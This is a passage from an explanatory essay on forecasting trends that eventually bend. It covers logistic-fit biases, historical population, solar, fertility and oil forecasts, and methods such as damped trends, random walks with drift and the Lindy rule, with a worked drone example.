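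*Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) used the same curve and amount of noise, but a standard fitting program with no starting range for the ceiling. Each fit used 16 points at random times from −5 onwards.

| Data up to time | Share of the ceiling reached | Fitted ceilings (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | The program found no answer |
| 0 | 50% | The program found no answer |
| 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
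| 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even when the quantity had reached 88% of its ceiling, some fits overestimated the ceiling by 70%. Using more points narrowed the ranges in the last two rows, but the program still failed in the first two. Cook's problem was also easier than usual because the data actually came from a logistic curve.

The engineer Constance Crozier gave a similar demonstration in 2020 with an animation that refitted a sigmoid each time a noisy data point was added. The fit was very poor during exponential growth and still wrong after more than 40 points, when the curve was rising in nearly a straight line. It matched the correct curve only once the data began to level off.

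A close fit to past data doesn't make a forecast reliable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* (2020) fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020, leaving out different days each time. Leaving out the most recent days changed the forecasts much more than leaving out the earliest ones. R², a common measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was above 0.99 every time, so R² alone gave no way to choose between the forecasts.

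### Why fitted curves tend to bend too soon

Sandberg and colleagues found two typical errors in sigmoid forecasts. The fitted inflection point tends to fall near the date of the forecast, and the fitted ceiling tends to be about twice the current level. For a logistic curve, these are the same error, because its inflection point lies at half the ceiling. When they repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point moved forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived around day 20. Someone who refits the curve every year could therefore predict each time that growth is about to slow.

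Theodore Modis, who estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to historical data, reports the same bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He writes that fitting programs make the curve level off as early and as low as their constraints allow, and that noise in the data makes this worse.

Twice the current level is also a reasonable guess for someone who knows only that the ceiling lies above the current level, y. Under a standard assumption for quantities of unknown scale, the probability that the ceiling exceeds some higher level z is y/z. The ceiling then has an even chance of being more than twice the current level and a one in ten chance of being more than ten times as high. A forecast that gives only the middle value leaves out this chance of a much higher ceiling.

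Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a ceiling fitted before the inflection point should usually be treated as a lower bound. Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest plausible ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent data heavily. This doesn't always remove the bias. One of Modis's forecasts, for the number of American Nobel laureates, was still 18% too low ten years later.

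Early fits can also put the ceiling too high. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (Tátrai and Várallyay, 2020) fitted curves to only the early data from Chinese provinces where the first wave had ended. After about ten days, the fitted ceiling was usually 10 to 50 times the final number of cases. It then fell towards the true value over the next 10 to 20 days. The lower-bound rule would have failed badly there, so with such early data it is better to treat the true ceiling as unknown than to assume it is higher than the fitted one.

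### How much of the curve is enough?

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), by Alain Debecker and Modis, gives the most detailed answer. They fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data and published tables of the errors. A forecaster who knows how noisy the data are and how much of the curve they cover can use the tables to look up the uncertainty in the ceiling. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the ceiling should be accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence as 95%.

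Uncertainty grows quickly when less of the curve is available. Debecker and Modis (2020) return to their earlier simulations in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* and show fits based on only the first 20% of the curve. In these fits, a 10% lower growth rate could go with a ceiling twice as high. Fits this early estimate the growth rate accurately enough for most purposes, but not the ceiling.

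The tables assume that the data come from a logistic curve, and Modis and Sandberg's team disagree about that assumption. Modis regards logistic growth as a natural law for anything that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, and accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as evidence that the law applies. The four curves that match up to their inflection point are a strong objection to this, because each would look perfectly logistic over the part the forecaster had seen, but three of them would level off at least 17% below the forecast. The errors in the tables are therefore best read as minimums for a process that isn't known to be logistic.

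Choosing the formula from the data is difficult too. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models that earlier authors had recommended and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. In tests on simulated data, they could often narrow the choice to a class of models, but picking the best single model was harder, so they combined the forecasts of several. This avoids relying on one arbitrary formula, but it can't add information about the ceiling that isn't in the data.

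### When a fit can work

A forecast becomes much easier if the ceiling is known independently. Suppose 5% of households own a product, ownership is growing at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, and there is good reason to expect every household to buy one eventually. If adoption is logistic and saturation has slowed growth only slightly so far, the inflection point comes after about ln(0.95/0.05)/0.5, or 5.9 years. If only 60% of households ever buy the product, it comes after about 4.8 years. Even a rough estimate of the ceiling can therefore give a useful date for the inflection point.

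For an epidemic, the ceiling can't exceed the population, and a model of how the disease spreads can lower that limit. If each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, new infections begin to fall once a share of about

1 − 1/R₀

of the population is immune. With R₀ at 2, that share is half. Infections already under way carry the total further, to about 80% in the simplest model. If R₀ is really 1.5, the total is about 58%. These figures assume that people mix at random and don't change their behaviour, and early estimates of R₀ for a new disease are themselves uncertain. But the estimate uses knowledge about transmission that isn't in the curve of cases.

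Knowing that the curve is symmetrical also helps, but only after the inflection point, when the forecaster can double the level at that point to get the ceiling. Before then, the forecaster can't use symmetry alone to predict when the curve will bend. Expecting symmetry also requires some knowledge of the process, because the first half of the curve can't show whether the second half will mirror it.

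More generally, forecasters can look for evidence about whatever causes the damping. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide to fitting models in biology, recommends measuring other outputs of the system, improving the structure of the model and adding prior knowledge. For a new product, this could mean asking people who haven't bought it whether they ever will. Their answers may be unreliable, but early sales figures leave these people out.

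Tátrai and Várallyay proposed a simpler test of when to trust a fit. They divided the fitted ceiling by the current number of cases and considered the forecast reliable if the result, R, was below 3, meaning that cases had passed a third of the fitted ceiling. In the Chinese provinces, after the period of huge overestimates, fits with R between 2 and 3 overestimated the final total by at most a factor of two.

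The ceiling in this rule comes from the same fit that the rule is supposed to check. If the fit puts the ceiling too low, R is also too low, and this error lets the forecast pass the test. This is likely because the fit is biased towards a ceiling of twice the current level, which gives an R of about 2 however early the epidemic is. Sandberg and colleagues therefore think the rule could be trusted only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence, and even then the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetrical.

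The rule failed badly for Brazil. Tátrai and Várallyay fitted data up to 27 March 2020 and predicted a total of 5,288 cases there, with an R of 1.55, well below 3. They had assumed that testing and social behaviour wouldn't change, but R couldn't show whether that was true. Brazil passed 5,288 cases by the end of March and had recorded more than seven million by the end of the year.

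## Have forecasters expected the bend too early or too late?

Forecasters have made both mistakes. Some expected growth to level off decades before it did, while others assumed a trend would continue when its cause was already weakening. The best-documented cases come from population and energy, because old forecasts in these fields are easy to check against later statistics.

### The American population

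In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed independently rediscovered Verhulst's logistic equation, as Shulman (1997) recounts in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*. They fitted it to the censuses from 1790 to 1910 and obtained

population in millions = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 · e^(−0.0313t))

where t is the number of years since 1780. The curve came within 3.5% of all 13 censuses. Its ceiling of 197 million was a little over twice the 1910 population, and its inflection point fell in 1914, shortly before Pearl and Reed did the calculation. In Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, both are typical results of fitting a logistic curve too early.

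The forecast did well for 20 years. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared it with three new censuses and found errors of 1.6%, 0.3% and 3.7%. Growth had slowed during the Depression of the 1930s, and refitting the curve with the new counts lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The table gives populations in millions.

| Year | Curve from 1920 | Curve from 1940 | Census count |
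|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122.4 | (used in the fit) | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | (used in the fit) | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

Revising the forecast with newer data made it worse, because the slow growth of the 1930s was temporary. Births rose sharply after the Second World War, immigration later recovered, and the population passed the ceilings of both curves during the 1960s. By 2000 the original curve was 34% too low and the revised one 38% too low.

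Pearl and colleagues had said that the curve would hold only if the conditions of growth, including economic and social ones, did not change seriously. The warning was sensible, but it gave little help to anyone using the forecast because nobody in 1920 could have known whether those conditions would change. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the later growth to the United States being an open system, which people can enter from outside. Pearl and Reed had considered immigration, but they expected it to decline as the country filled up. A later logistic fit to the censuses up to 2000, in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, puts the ceiling at 443 million.

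In 1936 Pearl and Sophia Gould also applied the method to the whole world and estimated a ceiling of about 2.6 billion people, which the population passed in the 1950s.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted these scenarios against the amount of solar power actually installed. In edition after edition, the scenarios showed yearly installations staying roughly flat from the date of publication, but they kept climbing. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites Hoekstra's chart as a leading example of a bend that forecasters expected too early.

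The IEA's 2010 World Energy Outlook projected 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2024. According to a 2015 review by Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell, the world reached that total in January 2015. By the end of 2024 it had more than ten times as much. Annual installations grew from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 in 2024, an average of 29% a year.

The IEA replies that its scenarios show what would happen under a given set of government policies and are not forecasts. That explains part of the gap, since many governments later adopted stronger policies. But flat installations imply that the loop described earlier, in which production lowers costs and lower costs raise sales, stops working almost at once, and there was no sign in the data that it had.

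Solar installations grew less regularly than Astral Codex Ten suggests, and hardly rose in 2012 or 2018. In late 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast a slight fall for 2026, partly because China had changed how it pays for solar electricity. A forecaster who predicts a bend every year will eventually be right, but that one success is weak evidence for the method.

### Births per woman

Forecasters can also expect a falling quantity to level off too soon. For decades, United Nations projections assumed that birth rates everywhere would eventually settle near replacement level, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant. This is about 2.1 in countries where few children die. The UN later lowered the assumed endpoint to 1.85 and then adopted a statistical model, but the model still let very low birth rates recover slowly. Demographers in general shared the old assumption,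 according to Eberstadt and Norrick (2026), in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?*

Astral Codex Ten shows that in countries with falling birth rates, each new projection flattened out from its starting date while actual births kept falling. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 births per woman in 2023 before rising slightly. The UN's assumption had some evidence behind it, because birth rates rose in much of Europe during the 2000s, but many of them fell again after 2010.

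Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). The UN expects global fertility to fall below replacement level around 2050, but a new analysis described in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) finds that it probably already has.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), says they found birth rates still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stability in any. The UN may have put the peak too late, but theirs could be too early if birth rates settle or recover sooner than the trend suggests.

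### A singularity in November 2026

The best-known forecast without any bend appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at overcoming natural limits, so its growth rate would rise with its size. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

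N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, with a singularity (the date when the formula reaches infinity) late in 2026. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by 7%. The fitted date corresponds to 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and points out that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

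The equation worked surprisingly well for three decades. The table compares it with later UN estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Population from the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate from the equation | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1995 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
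| 2005 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2015 | 16 | 7.5 | 8.7% | 1.2% |

Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 letter to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", among the later checks of the equation. The population did stay ahead of the equation's forecast until about 1993. But its growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and by the mid-1970s it was below the rate the equation required. Anyone who compared growth rates could have seen the forecast failing almost 20 years before the population fell behind it. The population took that long to fall behind because it had built up a lead of more than 10%, which slower growth took years to use up.

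Birth rates fell because people chose to have fewer children. Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for this, which is true of the equation but not of the paper. Von Foerster and colleagues discussed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children, though they expected this to be extremely difficult. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek warning against relying on past data. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population. The forecast is therefore a fair test of the equation, but not of what its inventors believed.

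On 13 November 2026, world population was about 8.3 billion, according to UN projections. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the data and found hyperbolic growth from 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. To describe the slowdown since 2000, Yakovenko changed the formula so that population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. This looks like the opposite mistake, ending growth too early, since UN figures had already reached that level by 2025 and were still rising by about 0.8% a year. The World Bank figures used in the fit are slightly lower, but they were also still rising.

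Demographers who made separate assumptions about births and deaths came closer than von Foerster's equation, which gives a world population of 7.0 billion in 2000. In 1958 the UN projected 6.3 billion for that year, and the actual figure was about 6.2 billion. The UN projection's errors for individual regions were larger and partly cancelled out.

### Peak oil

Hubbert's 1956 forecast for the United States held for half a century, but his forecast for the world was wrong. He started with estimates of all the oil that companies would ever extract. He then extended the historical production curve into a bell shape, making the area under it, which represents total production, equal to the estimate. For the United States without Alaska, a total of 150 billion barrels put the peak around 1965 and 200 billion put it around 1970, so a third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years.

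American production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day. This was about 17% above the peak of Hubbert's higher curve, but the curve's date was right. Production had dropped to 5 million barrels a day by 2008. Companies then began drilling sideways through shale and cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid, which released oil they could not previously extract at a profit. Production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

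Hubbert assumed the world would extract 1,250 billion barrels of oil in total, and he expected production to peak by 2000 at about 12 billion barrels a year. Actual production in 2000 was about twice that, and cumulative extraction has since passed his assumed total.

Later forecasters kept moving the date of the peak. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected production of conventional oil, which excludes shale, to begin falling before 2010. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes put the world peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. World crude production instead rose from about 74 million barrels a day in 2005 to 83 million in 2018, and the United States supplied more than half of the increase. Campbell and Laherrère did better, since the IEA dates the peak of conventional crude to 2008, but their forecast was little use to anyone who needed to know whether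 oil as a whole would run short.

### Why some forecasts held up better

Hubbert's American forecast had an advantage over Pearl and Reed's because its ceiling came from geology. Companies had already drilled so much of the country that geologists could estimate the remaining oil without relying on the shape of the production curve. Companies had explored far less of the rest of the world, and the geologists' estimate for it was much too low. Even the American estimate covered only the oil that existing methods could extract at acceptable prices, so shale drilling raised the ceiling by making more of the existing oil recoverable.

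Pearl and Reed had no independent estimate of how many people the United States could support, so their ceiling depended entirely on the assumption that growth would follow a logistic curve. The UN used replacement level as the endpoint for birth rates, but it had little reason to expect countries to stop there, because couples don't choose how many children to have in order to keep the world's population constant.

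The cause of a trend can also change even when past data fit a simple formula. Von Foerster's equation fit nineteen centuries of population growth but failed within a few decades, once larger and richer populations no longer had correspondingly more children. Forecasters of solar power made the opposite mistake, assuming that growth in installations would stop while falling costs and rising sales were still driving it. In both cases, evidence about the cause was more useful than a longer record of the trend.

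A forecast can also prompt people to change the outcome. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes how the Chinese missile scientist Song Jian used population projections to argue for the one-child policy of 1980. Song's team calculated that China could have more than four billion people within a century if women kept having three children each. Because China adopted the policy, we can't know how accurate that projection would otherwise have been. But most of the fall in China's birth rate came before 1980, and birth rates also fell in countries without such strict rules, so alarming forecasts explain only a small part of the worldwide decline.

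Oil companies responded more to prices than to forecasts. High oil prices after 2004 made shale drilling profitable, and the new supply postponed the shortage. A warning of scarcity can therefore look wrong later even if the scarcity was real at first.

### Which mistake is more common?

Famous failed forecasts don't show whether forecasters have more often expected the bend too early or too late, because they aren't a random sample. People remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong and forget most of those that were roughly right. A writer may also choose examples to support an argument. Astral Codex Ten lists only forecasts that predicted the bend too early, in reply to people who expect AI progress to level off soon. A writer who wanted to warn against extrapolation could instead use von Foerster's equation, the old trend in aircraft speeds and Elon Musk's sales target for Tesla.

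Counting failed forecasts is a poor way to tell whether forecasters usually expect the bend too early or too late. The IEA underestimated solar power in many editions of its outlook, but these were repeated mistakes about one trend, not independent cases. Someone who predicts each year that the bend is near also adds a failure every year until it comes, while someone who extends the trend is right until then.

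A fairer comparison would start with every forecast on a subject, including the successful ones. Researchers have come close to this in a few fields, with conflicting results. For *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year.

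Many energy forecasters in the 1970s made the opposite error and expected the bend too late, because they extended the rapid growth of earlier decades. *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey, found that American energy use in 2000 was near the bottom of the range that forecasters had predicted in the 1970s. Chan and colleagues found that stock analysts' long-term forecasts of profit growth were also too high on average and did little to identify which companies would grow fastest.

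## How can one forecast a trend that will bend at an unknown time?

A forecaster who can't predict when a trend will bend can still estimate the chance that it bends in each future year, then work out the consequences of each date. Four methods help: damping the trend, measuring how far past forecasts of similar trends went wrong, reasoning from the trend's age, and finding the input that will run out first. As Tsai and colleagues note, forecasters don't agree on a best method, partly because the choice depends on the available data.

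### Damped trends

The simplest method extends the trend but lets it fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed the standard version, in which the forecast for m periods ahead is

S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) · T

Here S is the current level, T is the current increase per period, and φ is a damping parameter, usually between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is 0.9, each increase is 90% of the one before, and the forecast levels off at S + T · φ/(1 − φ).

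For exponential growth, the forecaster can apply the formula to the logarithm of the quantity, so that T counts doublings. The table shows forecasts for a quantity that starts at 1 and has been doubling every year.

| Years ahead | Undamped | Damped, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 240 |
| Eventually | No limit | 512 |

If φ were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the ceiling would be 524,288, about a thousand times higher. In this form the damped trend is a Gompertz curve, so its ceiling is as hard to estimate from early data as that of any other sigmoid.

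The evidence for damping comes mostly from the Makridakis (M) competitions, in which forecasters predict the withheld final values of many series. Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the 1,001 series of an early competition, mostly business and economic data. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without. The gap was small one period ahead (8.3% and 8.7%) and wider 18 periods ahead (21.7% and 24.8%).

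Damping helped mainly with monthly and quarterly data, where trends were erratic. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of these, and its average error was about the same as without damping. When the trend was strong, forecasts from a commercial system that damped every series were well below the actual figures.

Gardner (2015) reports in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* that only one method beat the damped trend in the later M3 competition, which used 3,003 series. That method, Theta, in effect extends half the slope of a straight line fitted to the past data. *The M4 Competition* compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) report in *Forecasting* that the top entries combined several methods. Combining works best when the methods tend to make different mistakes.

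Gardner also interprets φ as the chance that a steady trend continues for another period before changing suddenly. When φ is 0.9, the trend has a 10% risk of ending in each period and lasts φ/(1 − φ), or nine, more periods on average. The smooth damped curve is the average of many possible paths that each end suddenly, even though no single path looks like the curve.

A damped forecast starts to bend from the day it is made, as the IEA's solar scenarios did, and Gardner accepts that it may be too low for strong trends. The competitions also tested forecasts of yearly data only a few years ahead (six years for the 1,001 series), so they provide little evidence about growth over decades.

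### Random walk with drift

Another approach is to extend the trend and use past forecasting errors to judge how wrong the result could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels. They assumed that

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each shock shifts the level permanently, so the forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from an old trend line.

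To test the model, Farmer and Lafond went back to each possible year in the data, estimated μ from the six most recent years, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. In theory, the average squared error at a horizon of τ years should grow in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate μ. The first term comes from shocks that pile up, and the second from errors in the estimated trend. With five yearly changes, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. With 20 changes, it is about six times as large.

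Actual errors grew at nearly this rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Each year's shock tended to resemble the previous year's, so Farmer and Lafond added a term for this. They then forecast the price of solar panels, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their formula gives a median of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13, and about a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013.

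This method doesn't try to predict bends, but its past forecast errors include the effects of any bends that occurred. Those bends weren't large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

The test probably makes trends look too dependable. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. The model also assumes that progress is equally likely to speed up or slow down, whereas damping can only slow a trend. The model is most useful for setting the range of a forecast while the trend lasts. That range should be wide for fast trends, because the typical yearly shock was roughly three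 quarters of the average yearly improvement.

### Gott's argument and the Lindy rule

The damped trend can represent a constant yearly risk of ending, but a forecaster rarely knows that risk. If a trend has already lasted a long time, the risk is probably low. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, starts by treating every constant risk between zero and some maximum as equally likely. After a while, the chance that something aged t₀ reaches a total age of t becomes approximately

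t₀/t

Something that has lasted ten years then has an even chance of lasting another ten, which is known as the Lindy rule. The risk of it ending in any given year falls with age only because the observer learns more about it, so the risk can fall even if the thing itself gets no sturdier.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same formula in a different way. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's life. There was then a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for another one-third to three times its current age. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

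*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) describes tests of a 95% version of the rule, which predicts that something will last for a further 1/39 to 39 times as long as it already has. Gott applied it to 44 plays running in New York on one day in 1993 and to the 313 world leaders then in power. Ord reports that by 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within the range, and the rule had been right for 94% of the leaders. These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the top of the range is 1,521 times the bottom.

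In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the Lindy rule to AI progress. If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old, and under the rule its chance of lasting at least two more years was 7/9, or 78%. The median remaining time was another seven years. Alexander wrote that the trend would last that long "on average", but Ord shows that the mean is infinite under this formula.

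The forecast depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. One could instead choose 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

| Assumed start | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 13% | 58% |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 41% |
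| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 17% |

Alexander defines the end of the trend as the moment it changes shape, so the 22% includes the chance of a speedup as well as a slowdown.

The rule's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Gott wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come specifically to see it begin. Similarly, people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become spectacular or has started to falter, so the moment they ask isn't random.

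Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes a more basic objection. The random-moment argument holds for something of unknown age. Once the observer knows the age, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last. If a play will certainly run for 100 days, on day 90 it has ten days left, not 90. Ord gives a similar example with human lives. A guess that people will live as long again as they already have is too high as often as it is too low, but it gives a ten-year-old only ten more years and a 90-year-old another 90.

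Caves concludes that the Lindy rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale. In 1996, Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that hadn't won the World Series since 1917. By that rule, the team had a 10% chance of winning a title by 2005. Assuming a one-in-30 chance every year raised the estimate to 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One result can't settle which estimate was better, but the second was based on relevant knowledge that the first left out. The rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only a trend's age, but any good evidence about the trend's cause should change the forecast.

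### Modelling the constraint

Specific knowledge can greatly narrow a forecast. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's rule gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Gott used the Constitution's two-term limit and the records of earlier presidents to narrow the range to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more.

For a growing quantity, the forecaster can split the total into the factors that produce it and ask which one can't keep growing. For example, the hours people spend watching a video service are

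households × share that subscribe × hours per subscribing household

Suppose these factors grow by 1%, 35% and 6% a year, so total viewing grows by about 45%. If 20% of households subscribe now, the share would reach 100% in 5.4 years. If only 60% will ever want the service, the share would reach that ceiling in 3.7 years. Total viewing would then grow by about 7% a year, the combined growth of the other two factors. Subscription growth will probably slow somewhat before the share reaches its ceiling, so each date is the latest the bend should come for that ceiling. The method gives a range of dates for the bend, a reason for it and a growth rate for afterwards. A curve fitted to total hours could not reliably provide any of these.

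Hubbert's ceiling for American oil, which he based on geology, worked better than the ceiling for the American population that Pearl and Reed fitted to past data. But a ceiling based on a physical limit misleads when the forecaster leaves out a way around that limit, as Hubbert did with shale drilling. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for decades.

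Once a trend has ended, its limit can seem more predictable than it was. Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets, engines that use a plane's own speed to compress air, reach their limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. But in the 1950s the Lockheed X-7, an unmanned ramjet aircraft, flew at more than four times the speed of sound, well above that figure. Alexander's other suggestion, that an economist could have foreseen that no country would pay for the next step, better explains why the speed record stalled.

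### Who has to justify the bend?

Some forecasters argue that a growth model is incomplete if it doesn't include a bend. Growth always ends, so an exponential curve will eventually be wrong, and people who see one may invest or plan their careers as if it would continue forever. These forecasters think that someone who doesn't know the ceiling should at least give a range for it.

Others reply that an exponential is a local model, like the assumption of constant gravity in a baseball calculation, so it needs a stated time limit but no ceiling. A sigmoid with an arbitrary ceiling looks more realistic but contains no more information, and its precise bend may give readers false confidence. Alexander argues that people who claim AI will never reach some worrying level should either model the causes of progress or explain why they don't use the Lindy rule.

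It is fair to ask for a mechanism from anyone who predicts a bend, and equally fair to ask for one from anyone who extends the trend. By Alexander's own rule, a seven-year-old trend has only a 26% chance of lasting another 20 years, so a confident forecast of 20 more years needs a mechanism as much as a forecast of a bend next year does. Over two years, the rule makes continuation more likely than a bend, so the person predicting a bend has more to explain.

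A forecaster who can't name a mechanism can still attach probabilities to dates, and should show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a country has 1,000 delivery drones and the number has doubled every year for six years. How many will it have in eight years?

The first step is to use the trend's age to estimate its chance of ending each year. By the Lindy rule, a trend that is n years old has a 1/(n + 1) chance of ending in the next year. For a six-year-old trend, the chance is one in seven in the first year, one in eight in the second if it survives the first, and so on.

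The second step is to look for a constraint. Suppose market research suggests that demand in the country will eventually level off at between 20,000 and 60,000 drones. At the current pace, the fleet would pass 20,000 in year five and 60,000 in year six. The forecaster therefore raises the risk of a bend to 40% in year five and 70% in each later year. These percentages are judgements, kept below 100% because the researchers may have missed new uses for drones.

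The forecaster also has to decide what happens after the trend ends. Here growth drops to 10% a year, starting in the year the trend ends.

| Year the trend ends | Risk if it has lasted until then | Overall probability | Drones after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 2,100 |
| 2 | 13% | 11% | 3,900 |
| 3 | 11% | 8% | 7,100 |
| 4 | 10% | 7% | 12,900 |
| 5 | 40% | 24% | 23,400 |
| 6 | 70% | 25% | 42,600 |
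| 7 | 70% | 8% | 77,400 |
| 8 | 70% | 2% | 140,800 |
| Later | | 1% | 256,000 |

The probability that the trend bends in a given year is that year's risk multiplied by the chance that the trend has lasted until then. For year five, that is 40% of 60%, or 24%. The median outcome is 23,400 drones and the average is about 30,000. There is a 75% chance of a fleet between 3,900 and 42,600, and an 11% chance of a larger one. Extending the trend without a bend would give 256,000.

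Each row also needs a margin of error, because the fleet won't exactly double every year. If a typical yearly shock is 20%, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about a factor of two after five years of growth. Uncertainty about when the doubling ends matters more, since it alone accounts for the elevenfold spread within the 75% range.

If the trend is really 12 years old and the other assumptions stay the same, the chance that it ends within four years drops from 40% to 25%, but the median stays at 23,400. With the original start date but no market research, the Lindy rule alone would give a 43% chance of reaching 256,000 drones. The demand estimate is therefore more important to check than the start date.

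If the fleet doubles again next year, the forecaster removes the first row and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.86 so that they add up to 100%. The chance that the trend ends in year five or six then rises from 49% to 57%. The calendar dates of those two years stay the same unless new evidence changes the demand estimate, whereas refitting a sigmoid every year moves the predicted bend.

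## Are AI capabilities still growing exponentially?

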